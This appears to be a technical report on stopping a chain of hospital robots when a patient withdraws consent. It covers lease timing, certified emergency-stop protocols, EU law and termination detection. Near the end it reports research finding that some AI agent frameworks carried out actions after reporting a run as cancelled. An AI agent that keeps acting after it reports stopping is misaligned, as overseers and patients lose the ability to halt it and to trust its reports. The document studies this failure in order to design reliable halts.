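On LoRa alone, the limit is longer than 300 milliseconds. If the button's battery failed just after the button sent a message, that message would arrive 250 milliseconds later and restart the timer. The motors would keep running for about 550 milliseconds after the failure, which is longer than the tablet budget allows.

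Other products have very different limits. RobotOpen, a protocol for hobby robots, typically disables a robot after 100 to 200 milliseconds without messages. A Servosila servo motor waits 5 seconds by default. The last column shows how far the bedside arm would travel at 0.5 m/s before it began to brake.

| System | Silence before it stops | Travel at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| RobotOpen | 100–200 ms | 5–10 cm |
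| *Athena* | 300 ms | 15 cm |
| Bu and colleagues | 1 s | 50 cm |
| Servosila | 5 s | 2.5 m |

The Servosila motor also starts again as soon as a new command arrives, which would be unsafe after a refusal.

### How long can permission last along a chain?

Suppose a monitor beside the bed listens for refusals and grants permission to the nurse robot. The nurse robot passes it to the pharmacy robot, which passes it to the bedside robot, so there are three links. Let L be the length of each lease and d the longest a message can take to cross one link.

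In the simplest design, each robot starts a fresh timer whenever a renewal arrives. The worst case begins when the monitor sends a renewal just before the patient refuses. The renewal reaches the nurse robot after d, and the nurse robot's permission lasts until d + L. Just before that moment, the nurse robot can send a renewal of its own to the pharmacy robot, whose permission then lasts until 2(L + d). Every link adds the same amount, so after n links

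T(fresh timers) = n × (L + d)

With 120-millisecond leases and a 20-millisecond delay (illustrative figures), the bedside robot could still have permission 420 milliseconds after the system recognised the refusal. That would leave only 30 milliseconds of the tablet budget for software and motors.

A better design gives the whole chain one expiry time. The monitor writes an end time into each renewal, and each robot copies it without extending it. No renewal from before the refusal can be valid for more than L after it, so

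T(shared expiry) = L + ε

where ε is now the largest clock error. The limit is 120 milliseconds plus clock error, however many robots there are. The message delay drops out because a renewal that arrives late has less time left.

This design relies on synchronized clocks, which may be difficult to maintain across robots from three manufacturers. If the bedside robot's clock is an hour behind, its permission lasts an extra hour. A robot that can't confirm the time should therefore not move.

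Engineers can avoid shared clocks by having the bedside robot request each renewal and start its timer when it sends the request. The monitor grants the renewal after that, so the robot's permission can't last more than one lease beyond the grant, provided the robot's clock runs at the right rate. But the request and the reply each cross three links, and the round trip takes up to 120 milliseconds in this example. A 120-millisecond lease could expire just as the reply arrives, so this method needs a longer lease.

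The monitor could also send renewals straight to the bedside robot. With only one link, the permission would run out within 140 milliseconds, even if the timer had just been renewed. The monitor would need something like Haklidir's delegation graph to find the bedside robot.

### How often would the robot stop for no reason?

Short leases stop the robot quickly after a refusal, but they also stop it when the network loses a few messages. Suppose the sender renews a 120-millisecond lease every 40 milliseconds, and a link loses 1% of messages independently (illustrative figures). If two renewals in a row are lost, the next is due just as the lease ends, so any delay makes it too late. With 90,000 renewals an hour and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing two in a row, each link would cause about nine needless stops an hour.

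A shared expiry time makes this worse, because each renewal uses up part of its life on the way. If every link takes the full 20 milliseconds, a 120-millisecond renewal has only 60 left when it reaches the bedside robot, and a single loss is enough to stop the arm. The renewal also has to survive three links, which raises the chance of losing it to about 3%. The number of needless stops an hour is

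stops = (3,600/r) × (1 − p) × pᵏ

where r is the time between renewals in seconds, p is the chance that one goes missing, and k is the number of losses in a row that lets the lease run out. The factor (1 − p) makes the formula count each run of losses only once.

| Shared lease over three links | Latest end of permission | Losses in a row that stop the arm | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ms | 120 ms + clock error | 1 | About 2,600 an hour |
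| 160 ms | 160 ms + clock error | 2 | About 77 an hour |
| 200 ms | 200 ms + clock error | 3 | About 2 an hour |
| 240 ms | 240 ms + clock error | 4 | About 1 every 15 hours |

The 240-millisecond lease looks like the best of these options. With a clock error of 10 milliseconds, it ends permission within 250 milliseconds, which leaves 200 milliseconds for software and motors. Fresh timers can take up to 420 milliseconds, even with 120-millisecond leases.

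These figures are very different if losses come in bursts. At 1% loss, one link loses 900 renewals an hour. The robot stops once if they are all lost in a single 36-second outage, but 180 times if they are lost in 0.2-second outages of five renewals each. Even the 240-millisecond lease runs out in each of the 0.2-second outages, although the average loss is the same as before.

Sending renewals more often doesn't help, because the outage blocks all of them. The lease has to outlast the usual outage, so a hospital needs to measure how long outages last on its own wards, which the average loss rate doesn't show. If outages often last longer than the tablet budget allows, no lease length will work unless the arm moves more slowly or the monitor is inside the bedside robot and connected by cable.

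Frequent false stops may lead staff to lengthen the lease or disable it. A false stop can also harm a patient whom the robot is holding, so when a lease expires, the robot should enter the safe state for that stage of the task and not simply lose power.

When the connection returns, the next renewal shows that the permission still stands, so the robot could continue without asking the patient again. This is safe only if the monitor keeps a permanent record of every refusal. Otherwise, a monitor that restarted during the outage might lose its record of the patient's refusal and start renewing the permission again. The robot should also check where the patient is before it moves, because she may have leaned forward during the outage.

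### Carrying on for a limited time

Researchers at Georgia Tech had a similar problem with the Robotarium, a set of small robots that people can program over the internet. The robots stopped abruptly whenever commands didn't arrive, which made their movements jerky and disrupted experiments. In *Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mayya and Egerstedt (2017) let each robot keep moving for a "safe time horizon" before it stops.

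A central computer works out everywhere the neighbouring robots could be at each moment, whatever they do. To make the calculations fast enough, it encloses each of these areas in an ellipse. It then calculates how long a robot could keep following its current command without entering any of the areas, and sends that time with every command. If the connection fails, the robot repeats its last command for that long and then stops.

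In a test with four wheeled robots patrolling a corridor, one robot lost its connection at 9 seconds, kept moving until 14 seconds, then stopped. Another lost its connection at 28 seconds but regained it before its safe time ran out, so it didn't have to stop. Mayya and Egerstedt prove that a disconnected robot cannot collide with another during its safe time, but the proof treats the robots as points, so a real system would have to add a margin for their width.

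The method guarantees only that robots don't collide with each other, which isn't enough when a patient withdraws consent. An arm that repeated its last command for five seconds at 0.5 m/s would travel 2.5 metres. The method would allow this even if the patient who had just refused were in the arm's path, as long as no other robot was.

But a hospital could borrow the idea of recalculating the limit for each command. With the braking figures from the tablet budget, an arm two metres from the patient could continue for about 3.5 seconds before it had to brake, compared with 0.75 seconds at 0.60 metres. The lease could therefore be longer when the arm is far away and shorter as it approaches, which would prevent many needless stops early in the movement. The patient might still be alarmed if the robot kept coming for three seconds after she told it to stop, so a long lease is easier to justify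 when the arm is moving around a store cupboard than when it is moving towards her.

### Leases on a commercial robot

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot uses leases, but they work somewhat differently from Gray and Cheriton's. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a lease gives a program ownership of the robot, or of a part such as the arm or the gripper, so that only one program at a time can command it. The owner has to keep sending signals to retain the lease. If the signals stop, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may take over. If the owner starts sending them again before that happens, the lease becomes "fresh" again. Because a stale lease only makes the robot available to a new owner, the robot needs other mechanisms to stop it when the signals stop.

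Each Spot lease has a number, and its owner can delegate control by creating sub-leases for other programs. For example, a planner with lease 6 can give a navigation program sub-lease [6, 1]. If another program then takes over the robot and receives lease 7, Spot rejects further commands under lease 6 and all its sub-leases.

After a refusal, a consent monitor could take the lease, which would cut off every program to which the planner had delegated control, without contacting any of them. It would also have to send a stop command, because rejecting new commands doesn't cancel one that the robot has already accepted. Boston Dynamics says that only a person who understands what they are interrupting should take control by force, so a monitor that did this automatically would go against its advice. Lease numbers also apply to a single robot, so taking lease 7 on the bedside robot would not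 affect the pharmacy robot.

Spot's stop service comes closer to a consent lease. An engineer lists one or more "endpoints", programs that must check in with the robot within a set time. Boston Dynamics explains that the robot sends a number with each reply, and the endpoint has to return it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer, so a frozen program that keeps repeating an old message can't keep the motors on.

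The engineer chooses the time limit. For the endpoint that the robot's firmware checks, it can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Since release 3.3, Spot can also run without any endpoints. The hospital has to check the settings on its own robot, because having the service doesn't guarantee a short limit.

A newer service lets engineers specify a series of responses to silence. In the example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, starts to return automatically after 15, switches off its motors after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. Those delays may suit a robot inspecting an empty factory, but they are too long for the bedside arm, which would reach the patient in 1.2 seconds. The service can also bring the robot to a controlled stop before switching off the motors, and that stop would be a better first response on a ward.

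### Why expiring credentials are too slow

Robots also use DDS Security, an extension to the DDS standard that gives each program a certificate proving its identity and a signed document listing what it may do. Both have an end date, but programs usually check them when they first connect, so unlike a lease, they may not stop an arm that is already moving when the date passes.

Clark Tucker, who works for a DDS vendor, raised the issue of credentials expiring during operation with the Object Management Group (OMG), which maintains the standard. *Handling expiration of Permissions or Certificates during operation* (Tucker, 2017) suggests either letting the programs keep communicating or having the middleware check the dates regularly and disconnect programs whose credentials have expired. Tucker thought the details could probably be left to each vendor. OMG merged his request with a related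 one.

Support has improved since then but still varies by product and version. An older RTI manual lists revocation of identities and permissions as unsupported, while a later one has sections on certificates that expire or become invalid while programs are running. *Support dynamic certificates and permissions*, Pardo-Castellote's proposal for the next version of the standard, would add lists of revoked certificates and online checks of their status, but it was still open in July 2025. Earlier versions of Fast DDS accepted permissions signed by an authority whose certificate had expired, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-24807*, which rates the impact as low and lists the versions that fix it.

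Withdrawing only some permissions is also awkward. A request recorded by OMG (2017) calls the permissions "monolithic", because adding one means creating and signing a whole new document. Removing one presumably takes the same work, so a patient who says "Not the medicine, but stay" would have to wait while the system signed and sent out a new document.

Even with better support for revocation, identifying a robot and permitting it to move would remain separate jobs. A certificate shows that the pharmacy robot is one of the hospital's machines and may send requests to the bedside robot, and it can reasonably last for months. Permission to move a tablet towards a particular patient has to be renewed many times a second, and signing new certificates at that rate would be impractical.

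One developer has tried to add a check between the two. *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a post on the ROS forum, describes RLSOK, a program that issues short-lived permits and checks them just before the robot's software sends a command. The developer reports results only from simulated hardware, and the first person to reply questioned what the software actually does. Like Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor, such a check could block the next command after a refusal but could not stop a movement already under way.

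RCAN, the message format for permissions between robots, shows how far apart the two time scales can be. It is a small project's draft, not an established industry standard, although the project labels version 3.2.2 "stable". The rules described here come from version 1.5, which RCAN (2026) lists as archived.

RCAN's *Command Delegation and Chain of Custody* requires a command from one robot to another to carry a signed record of up to four handovers, starting with the person who gave the authority. The receiving robot rejects the command if any signature is more than an hour old. This limit also applies to the first signature, so later handovers can't extend the original permission, much as with a shared expiry time. In Haklidir's example, the patient had agreed to her care three hours before the tablet arrived, so the bedside robot would reject the command unless someone had signed again.

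An hour is far too long for a refusal to take effect, but revocation can take that long or longer. RCAN's *Robot Identity Revocation* requires a central registry to tell every robot it can reach when it revokes one of them. A robot that misses the message may rely on its stored copy of the registry's records for an hour by default. If it then can't reach the registry, it may keep accepting commands from other owners' robots for up to an hour before rejecting them. If the second period starts when the first ends, it could trust a revoked robot for two hours.

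The draft treats stopping differently from every other command. A robot must accept an emergency stop even from a machine whose identity the registry has revoked, but it must reject that machine's request to resume. An earlier version of RCAN also requires a robot to stop safely when it loses its network, within a time limit that may be only a fraction of a second. That rule wouldn't help if the bedside robot lost contact with the registry but could still receive commands from the pharmacy robot, because its network would appear to be working and the arm would keep moving.

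## Could the certified emergency stop do the job, and what does the law require?

Factories already use the red emergency stop button to stop machines dependably. Makers of safety equipment can send its signal over an ordinary network and state the longest time the machine will take to react, which standard ROS 2 and DDS can't do. A hospital might therefore consider sending a patient's refusal through the same kind of channel.

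### What an emergency stop must do

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine does, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. The stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

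The emergency stop suits a refusal in two ways. Nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing the button, so the patient needn't work out what three robots will do next. While the stop lasts, no start command can take effect, so a planner with "give morning medicine" on its list can't set the arm moving again. Once a nurse resets the button, though, the planner could request the same tablet, because the reset doesn't change the task list.

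Other requirements make the emergency stop less suitable for withdrawn consent. Under ISO 13850, it may supplement other protective measures but not replace them. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, lists only stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and both end with the power off. The category 2 stop, which would let the arm draw back from the patient's face, is a separate control function. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to trigger a reversal, so a designer could build in a short retreat, but afterward the arm would have no power until someone reset it.

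### What a safety level claims

Two standards grade how reliably a safety function works. ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e, with e the highest, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For machinery, both grades depend largely on PFH, which ISO describes as the average frequency of a dangerous failure of the safety function. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to stop the machine when it should.

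EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) gives a range of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour for SIL 3. At the upper end, one machine running continuously would have such a failure about once in 1,140 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have slightly less than one a year. Manufacturers often claim less than SIL 3 for their robots. MiR's *Safety functions overview* rates one speed-monitoring function on a mobile robot at performance level d, with 2.38 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 480 years.

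The claim covers a whole function, so engineers add up its parts:

PFH(total) = PFH(sensor) + PFH(logic) + PFH(actuator) + PFH(connection)

This is a serious problem for a spoken refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that the patient refuses something once a day and the speech detector misses 6% of refusals. That is 0.0025 missed refusals an hour, or 25,000 times the SIL 3 limit. The comparison is rough, because safety levels cover equipment faults, not misheard words. But a certified connection doesn't help if the speech detector misses the refusal. A button with certified contacts would fit the calculation much better, if the patient can reach it.

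### Carrying a stop over an untrusted network

Safety engineers once gave emergency stops their own wiring. Newer safety protocols send the signal through ordinary switches and cables. They treat this network as a "black channel", meaning that the designers assume it is completely unreliable and put all the checks in the devices at each end. ODVA's *CIP Safety* (2020) explains that the aim was to make network failures send the machine to a known safe state, not to build a network that couldn't fail.

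Three widely used protocols apply this idea in slightly different ways.

| Problem | PROFIsafe | CIP Safety | Safety over EtherCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, repeated or reordered messages | Running number | Time stamp | Sequence number |
| Late messages | Watchdog | Age limit on the data | Watchdog at both ends |
| Messages from or to the wrong device | Codename for the connection | Production identifier | Connection number |
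| Corrupted data | Checksum | Checksum | Checksum |
| Reaction | Replaces the data with fail-safe values, usually zero | Goes to the safe state | Resets the connection and keeps outputs in the safe state |

An emergency stop button beside the bed would send "not pressed" to the bedside robot every few milliseconds, then send "stop" when the patient pressed it. If the network lost every message from then on, the watchdog would still stop the robot, much as an expired lease would.

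The safety protocols handle some of the network faults described earlier. A simple timer measures only the gap since the last message, so a queue that delayed every message by two seconds would never trigger it. A CIP Safety receiver calculates how old each message is and discards any that are over the limit. In Safety over EtherCAT, the controlling device sends the next message only after it receives a valid reply to the last one. In PROFIsafe, both ends generate the same sequence of numbers and use the current number to calculate the checksum without transmitting it, so an old message that a switch stored and resent fails the check.

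According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), the PROFIsafe protocol accounts for fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, less than 1% of the rate SIL 3 allows. Its error detection works even on a channel that corrupts one bit in a hundred. However, PROFIsafe protects only the messages, and running it on an ordinary computer doesn't make that computer a safety device.

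Older equipment may also need checking. ODVA's *CIP Safety Embracing IEC 61784-3 Edition 4* explains that the 2021 edition of the standard behind these protocols added requirements on late messages and false senders, and that CIP Safety dropped one of its older message formats as part of the update.

### A worked response time

ABB's *Safety function response time*, part of the manual for a safety controller, shows how to calculate the longest delay between an input signal and the resulting output:

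t(response) = t(input) + W₁/2 + t(logic) + W₂/2 + t(output) + max(W₁, W₂)/2

W₁ and W₂ are the watchdog times for the network transfers from the input device to the controller and from the controller to the output device. ABB assumes a normal transfer takes at most half its watchdog time. The last term allows for a single fault, in which one transfer takes its full watchdog time.

In ABB's example with a digital input and a PROFINET network, both watchdogs are 30 milliseconds:

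14.5 + 15 + 6 + 15 + 8 + 15 = 73.5 ms

Without PROFINET, shorter watchdog timeouts reduce the total to 58.5 milliseconds. An analogue sensor on the PROFINET system raises the total to 135.5 milliseconds because its input module is slower. ABB's calculation assumes only one fault at a time. If both transfers took their full 30 milliseconds, the digital example would take 88.5 milliseconds.

ABB advises setting watchdog times about 30% above the longest response that engineers measure in tests. Tests alone can't guarantee that later messages will stay within this limit, but the watchdog enforces it by causing a stop when a message takes too long.

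At 0.5 m/s, the bedside arm would travel 3.7 cm in 73.5 milliseconds, and the signal would use about a sixth of the 0.45 seconds left in the tablet budget. This is only part of the halt time, because Phoenix Contact's *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)* measures from when the input module receives the signal to when the output module sends the command, which leaves out recognition and braking. Siemens' *Configuring the safety program* requires the longest response to be shorter than the "process safety time", during which a process can run uncontrolled without becoming dangerous. The tablet budget applies the same test to a refusal.

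A wireless link needs more tolerance for lost messages, which makes the stop slower. Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2* gives a formula for this:

t(response) = 2P + 2D(L + 1)

P is the processing time at each end, D is the time allowed for data on each path, and L is the number of lost packets the system tolerates. If P is 10 milliseconds and D is 20 (illustrative figures), the response takes 60 milliseconds when the system tolerates no losses, 220 when it tolerates four, and 420 when it tolerates nine, which is nearly the whole tablet budget. An outage longer than the system tolerates stops the robot, just as it ends a lease. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International permits wireless links only where needless stops are rare enough.

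### Why a refusal needs more than a stop button

ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop's span of control as a predetermined section of the machinery. On a ward, that section might include a robot holding up another patient and leave out the pharmacy robot two floors below. In a warehouse, stopping everything can be the right choice. Modern Materials Handling's *Warehouse Safety* describes a robot maker that wanted a wireless way to stop all of a client's robots at once, partly because employees risked injury reaching for the button on a moving machine.

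The section doesn't have to be a fixed place. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) presents a portable switch that can move between wireless cells and still stop the machines in them. *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans* (Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes zones whose boundaries a system can redraw in real time. Both still select robots by location, but a refusal concerns a task, and the robots working on it may be anywhere in the hospital.

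An ordinary emergency stop also doesn't identify whose permission has ended or for what, so it can't carry out a request like "Not the medicine, but stay". PROFIsafe could carry that information, since it allows up to 123 bytes of safety data, more than enough for a patient number and a task number. But somebody would have to write certified logic to determine what each refusal covers, and for an unclear "no" there may be no rule that an assessor could approve.

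The strongest objection used to be that these channels can't follow a chain that forms during the task. Engineers configure Safety over EtherCAT connections in advance, and CIP Safety devices also need configuration before use. In factories that often rearrange their machines, the operator or an outside body has to test and certify the safety functions repeatedly, according to Computer&Automation's *Modular safety in the SmartFactory*.

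A newer protocol, OPC UA Safety, weakens this objection. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *OPC UA Safety*, it allows connections with changing partners, which PROFIsafe did not. The OPC Foundation's *OPC UA Safety* names autonomous mobile robots as a use for them. A "provider" sends data to a "consumer" without needing to check who the consumer is. The OPC Foundation explains that engineers can therefore add new consumers without updating the provider. Each consumer has its own timeout, and the clocks don't have to be synchronized.

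In the hospital, a monitor beside each bed could act as a provider that keeps sending the message "permission stands". Any robot that joined the chain would connect to that patient's monitor and stop if the messages ended. The leases described earlier would then run over a certified channel, with a separate source for each patient.

The robot still has to connect to the right patient's monitor. If the pharmacy robot's ordinary planning software passed on the number of the next bed, the certified channel would reliably deliver the wrong patient's permission. If the robot never connected to any monitor, it would get no signal, and the monitor wouldn't detect that the robot was missing. The hospital would have to allow the robot to move only while connected, and certify the part that chooses the monitor as well as the part that carries its messages.

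The protocol became an international standard in February 2025. IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) applies only to safety devices and mainly covers links between controllers. A bedside robot would therefore need a safety controller that supports the protocol, and adding it to the robot's ROS 2 computer would not be enough.

### A certified stop beneath selective cancellation

Alternatively, a certified stop inside the bedside robot could end the movement near the patient, and ordinary software could then determine what she refused and cancel the right tasks along the chain. Mobile machines already divide the work in a similar way. HMS Networks' *Safety Integration in Mobile Machines* (2026) describes vehicles with their own safety sensors and logic for fast reactions, and a wireless link that lets emergency stops elsewhere in the building affect them.

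With the figures used so far, the system recognises the refusal after 0.30 seconds and the certified signal takes another 0.0735 seconds. If the brakes act at once, the arm travels 0.19 m before braking and 0.125 m while braking, and stops about 0.29 m from the patient. The cancellation could then take the 1.22 seconds calculated earlier for three slow robots without bringing the tablet any closer to her.

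| | Emergency stop alone | ROS 2 cancellation alone | Local stop, then cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest reaction time | Stated, and enforced by a timer | Usually unknown | Stated for the robot beside the patient |
| What stops | Everything in the zone | The tasks it names | That robot first, then the named tasks |
| Robots that join during the task | Only if the protocol allows new partners | If every robot forwards the request | As for cancellation |
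| What allows a restart | A manual reset | Any new request | Fresh consent, if developers require it |

Uncertified software can safely be used to stop the robot if it can trigger the stop but never release it. If a speech detector picked up a "no" from a television programme, the robot would halt needlessly, but a fault in the detector couldn't set a halted arm moving. The MiR robot has an input for this kind of trigger and makes an emergency stop when an external device drops the input's voltage to zero. That is a category 0 stop, so a gentler protective stop would suit the tablet better.

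Drawing the arm back is harder because the arm has to move after the stop and before any fresh consent. Certified motor-drive functions can help. The PROFIsafe description lists "safely limited speed" and "safe direction" among them. An arm with such functions might retreat slowly within certified limits even if its planning software were faulty.

The design gives the pharmacy robot no guarantee, because it still depends on uncertified cancellation. If two robots were lifting the patient together, both would need the certified stop.

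### Is any robot middleware certified?

Certified safety protocols can run on robots that also use ROS 2. ICube Robotics' *FSoE tutorial*, for instance, teaches Safety over EtherCAT to ROS 2 developers. The certification it mentions applies to the protocol, and running ROS 2 on the same machine doesn't certify ROS 2.

Some commercial products based on ROS 2 and DDS have certificates or supporting evidence, mostly for vehicles. Apex.AI sells software derived from ROS 2 that the testing body TÜV Nord certified for cars at ASIL D, the highest level of ISO 26262. RTI offers a version of its DDS product with evidence for the strictest level of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Either would give a hospital more reason to trust the program that handles a cancellation. But neither standard covers care robots, and certifying the software doesn't limit the delay over the ward's Wi-Fi.

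### What EU law requires

Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as giving it. The same rule makes sense for robots, since a patient who agreed by saying "yes" shouldn't have to find a button to refuse. But the GDPR covers the processing of personal data, so it might require the robot to stop recording the patient without requiring its arm to stop moving. Even the recording may continue. Haklidir points out that health data can have a legal basis other than consent, such as protecting someone's life.

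The EU's AI Act comes closer to a halt signal. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This gives the power to the overseer, probably a nurse on a ward, rather than to the patient. The article sets no time limit for the halt. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would probably include a medical robot.

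The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive that has similar rules on stopping. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks, but the regulation gives no figure in seconds. Where machines are designed to work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if letting it continue would be dangerous. The regulation adds a requirement that autonomous mobile machinery have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine remotely.

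Haklidir concluded that EU law doesn't deal with consent passing between robots after checking these three laws and the revised Product Liability Directive against seven aspects of consent in robot chains. Of the 28 combinations of law and aspect, he found an explicit obligation in two, both about irreversible physical effects, and loosely related provisions in six.

The finding seems right, since none of the provisions described here mentions a robot passing a person's permission to another robot. But his comparison has no category for stopping, and he discusses neither the stop button in Article 14 nor the rule on machines that work together. That rule partly fills the gap, because it can require one control to stop several robots. It depends on danger rather than permission, so it would cover two arms lifting a patient but probably not a pharmacy robot preparing a dose she has refused.

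The liability directive applies only after harm has occurred, but it could still give manufacturers a reason to build a working halt, especially if a court asked why a refusal reached one robot and not the next.

None of the four sets a deadline for stopping a group of robots. California's AB 1777, a 2024 law, comes closer for driverless cars. Emergency officials can send a manufacturer an electronic message marking an area, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The bedside arm could travel 60 metres in that time, and the limit covers only giving the instruction, not how long the cars take to leave.

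## How can anyone know that the whole chain has stopped?

Suppose the patient refuses her tablet and the halt signal works. The arm stops, and the nurse, pharmacy and bedside robots all report that their tasks are canceled. The nurse robot tells her that everything has stopped. But before she refused, the pharmacy robot had put an order for a second tablet into a queue on a hospital server. Ten minutes later, a delivery robot takes the order from the queue and sets off for her bed.

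All three reports were true, because each robot reported only on its own task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe the same failure in software. A controller cancels a task, revokes its credential and detects that the task's program has exited, but a message already in a queue can still cause a new effect. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured a related problem in widely used frameworks for AI agents, where some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

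The patient needs the chain to reach quiescence, meaning that no remaining message, task or credential can cause a new effect under the permission she has withdrawn.

### What the usual signs of stopping leave open

| Sign | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A server accepts a cancel request | The server will try to end the task | The arm is still moving, or another robot is still working on part of the task |
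| A task ends as "canceled" | That task is over | An order it created earlier starts a new movement |
| A program exits | That program is no longer running | A motor controller follows the program's last command |
| An issuer revokes a credential | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | A robot finishes work it had already accepted |
| A robot's queue is empty | No work was waiting there when the robot checked | A message arrives a moment later |

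Even several of these signs together don't prove that the chain has stopped, because all of them can be true while it is still running. Empty queues on every robot aren't enough either. The pharmacy robot may check its outgoing queue just before it sends a command, and the bedside robot may check its incoming queue just before the command arrives, so both correctly report that they had no work when they checked.

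### Counting the messages

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, called termination detection, since about 1980. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) sets out the usual rules. A program is either active or passive. Only an active program can send a work message, and a passive program becomes active only when it receives a work message. Under these rules, the work has ended if every program is passive and no work message is in transit.

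Counting the messages sent and received can reveal a message still in transit. In this example, the nurse robot has asked the pharmacy robot for a tablet, and the pharmacy robot has just sent a command to the bedside robot.

| Robot | State | Messages sent | Messages received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Idle | 1 | 0 |
| Pharmacy | Idle | 1 | 1 |
| Bedside | Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 |

Every robot is idle, but the totals differ by one, so a command is still on its way.

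The totals can be misleading if a monitor polls the robots at different moments. Suppose the pharmacy robot has just sent the nurse robot the only message so far, "dose ready".

1. The monitor questions the nurse robot, which is idle and has sent and received nothing.
2. "Dose ready" reaches the nurse robot. It sends a reply to the pharmacy robot and a command to the bedside robot, then becomes idle again.
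3. The reply arrives. The monitor questions the pharmacy robot, which is idle and has sent one message and received one.
4. The monitor questions the bedside robot, which is idle and has received nothing, because the command is still in transit.

The totals now match, with one message sent and one received, and every robot was idle when the monitor checked it, but the bedside robot is about to move. The course notes *Termination Detection* compare the counts for each pair of robots separately. That would expose the problem, because the pharmacy robot has received a reply that the nurse robot sent only after reporting its own count.

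Another remedy is to question all the robots again after the first round. Let R₁ be the total received in the first round and S₂ the total sent in the second. Counts never go down, and robots can't receive more messages than they have sent. At the moment the first round ended, therefore,

R₁ ≤ messages received ≤ messages sent ≤ S₂

If R₁ equals S₂, the two quantities in the middle must also be equal, so no message was in transit at that moment. No robot can have received a message after giving its first answer either, so all the robots were still idle. In the example, R₁ is 1 and S₂ is at least 3, so the monitor has to keep checking.

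Mattern's *Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (1987) presents several counting methods for networks where messages can take any finite time and arrive out of order. Hospital Wi-Fi can also lose a message completely. The counts of sent and received messages would then never match, which would delay the all-clear but not produce a false one.

### Letting each robot answer for the work it passed on

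Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) designed a method for machines that "may delegate (repeatedly) subtasks to their neighbors". Each machine returns exactly one signal for every message it receives, without being asked, but it may have to delay that signal.

Let C be the number of messages a robot has received and not yet answered, and D the number it has sent without yet getting a signal in return. The robot may return a signal only if

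C > 1 or (C = 1 and D = 0)

It also has to keep C above zero while it still has messages to send, and the last message it answers is the one that first set it to work.

In the hospital chain, the nurse robot sends the delivery task to the pharmacy robot, which sends a command to the bedside robot. The pharmacy robot may finish its own work early, but it can't signal the nurse robot while its D is still 1. Once the bedside robot finishes and returns its signal, the pharmacy robot can return its own. The nurse robot's D then falls to zero, which shows that all the work has ended. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that this D never reaches zero before the work ends, and that it always does so within a limited number of steps afterward.

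The method suits a chain that forms during the task, because the nurse robot needs only its own counter and no list of the other robots. It would also have detected the order in the opening example if the queue server took part, since the server would not have sent its signal until the order was complete or deleted. The method requires one extra signal for every message.

A crashed robot never returns its signal, so the nurse robot would wait forever. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) adds crash handling to a different method, in which idle machines pass a token with message counts around a ring. This version keeps a separate count for each machine so that the others can discard the counts of a crashed one. Discarding them makes sense for a computation, which ends when its computer crashes. But a robot's arm may keep moving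 after its program has crashed, so the monitor should treat the robot as unaccounted for.

Termination detection also does not establish exactly what the patient wants to know. If the pharmacy robot has a timer set for the evening dose, every robot can be idle with no message in transit, and the timer will still start a new delivery. The usual rules don't allow for such a timer because they assume that only a message can wake an idle program. On a busy ward, the pharmacy robot may always be working for someone, so a monitor that waited for it to become idle could never report that the patient's own task had ended.

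### Ending one permission and accounting for its effects

Zhu and Wang's protocol instead checks whether a particular permission can still cause a new effect. It gives each permission a version number. The patient's permission might be at version 4, for example, when she refuses.

1. **End the permission.** A central ledger permanently retires version 4, and no program can use it to delegate new work after that. The same entry fixes the list of programs, queues and other places the check must cover, and the list of messages already sent under version 4.
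2. **Fence each effect point.** A fence is a check at the last point before an effect that refuses commands issued under ended permission. Every program that can cause an effect installs one against version 4. It also issues a receipt for any command that it accepted before the fence was in place and that could still matter. Each program only has to put its own events in order, so their clocks don't have to agree.
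3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between programs has its own identifier and must end in exactly one way: a listed program accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. Identifiers are safer than totals, because two different messages can't cancel each other out as they did in the misleading count.
4. **Report the result.** Each program signs a report, and a separate verifier combines the reports into one verdict.

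The verdict is "quiescent" only if every fence is in place and every task and message is accounted for. If there is evidence that something can still take effect, such as an order waiting in an unfenced queue, the verdict is "not quiescent". If evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate", no matter how long the chain has been silent.

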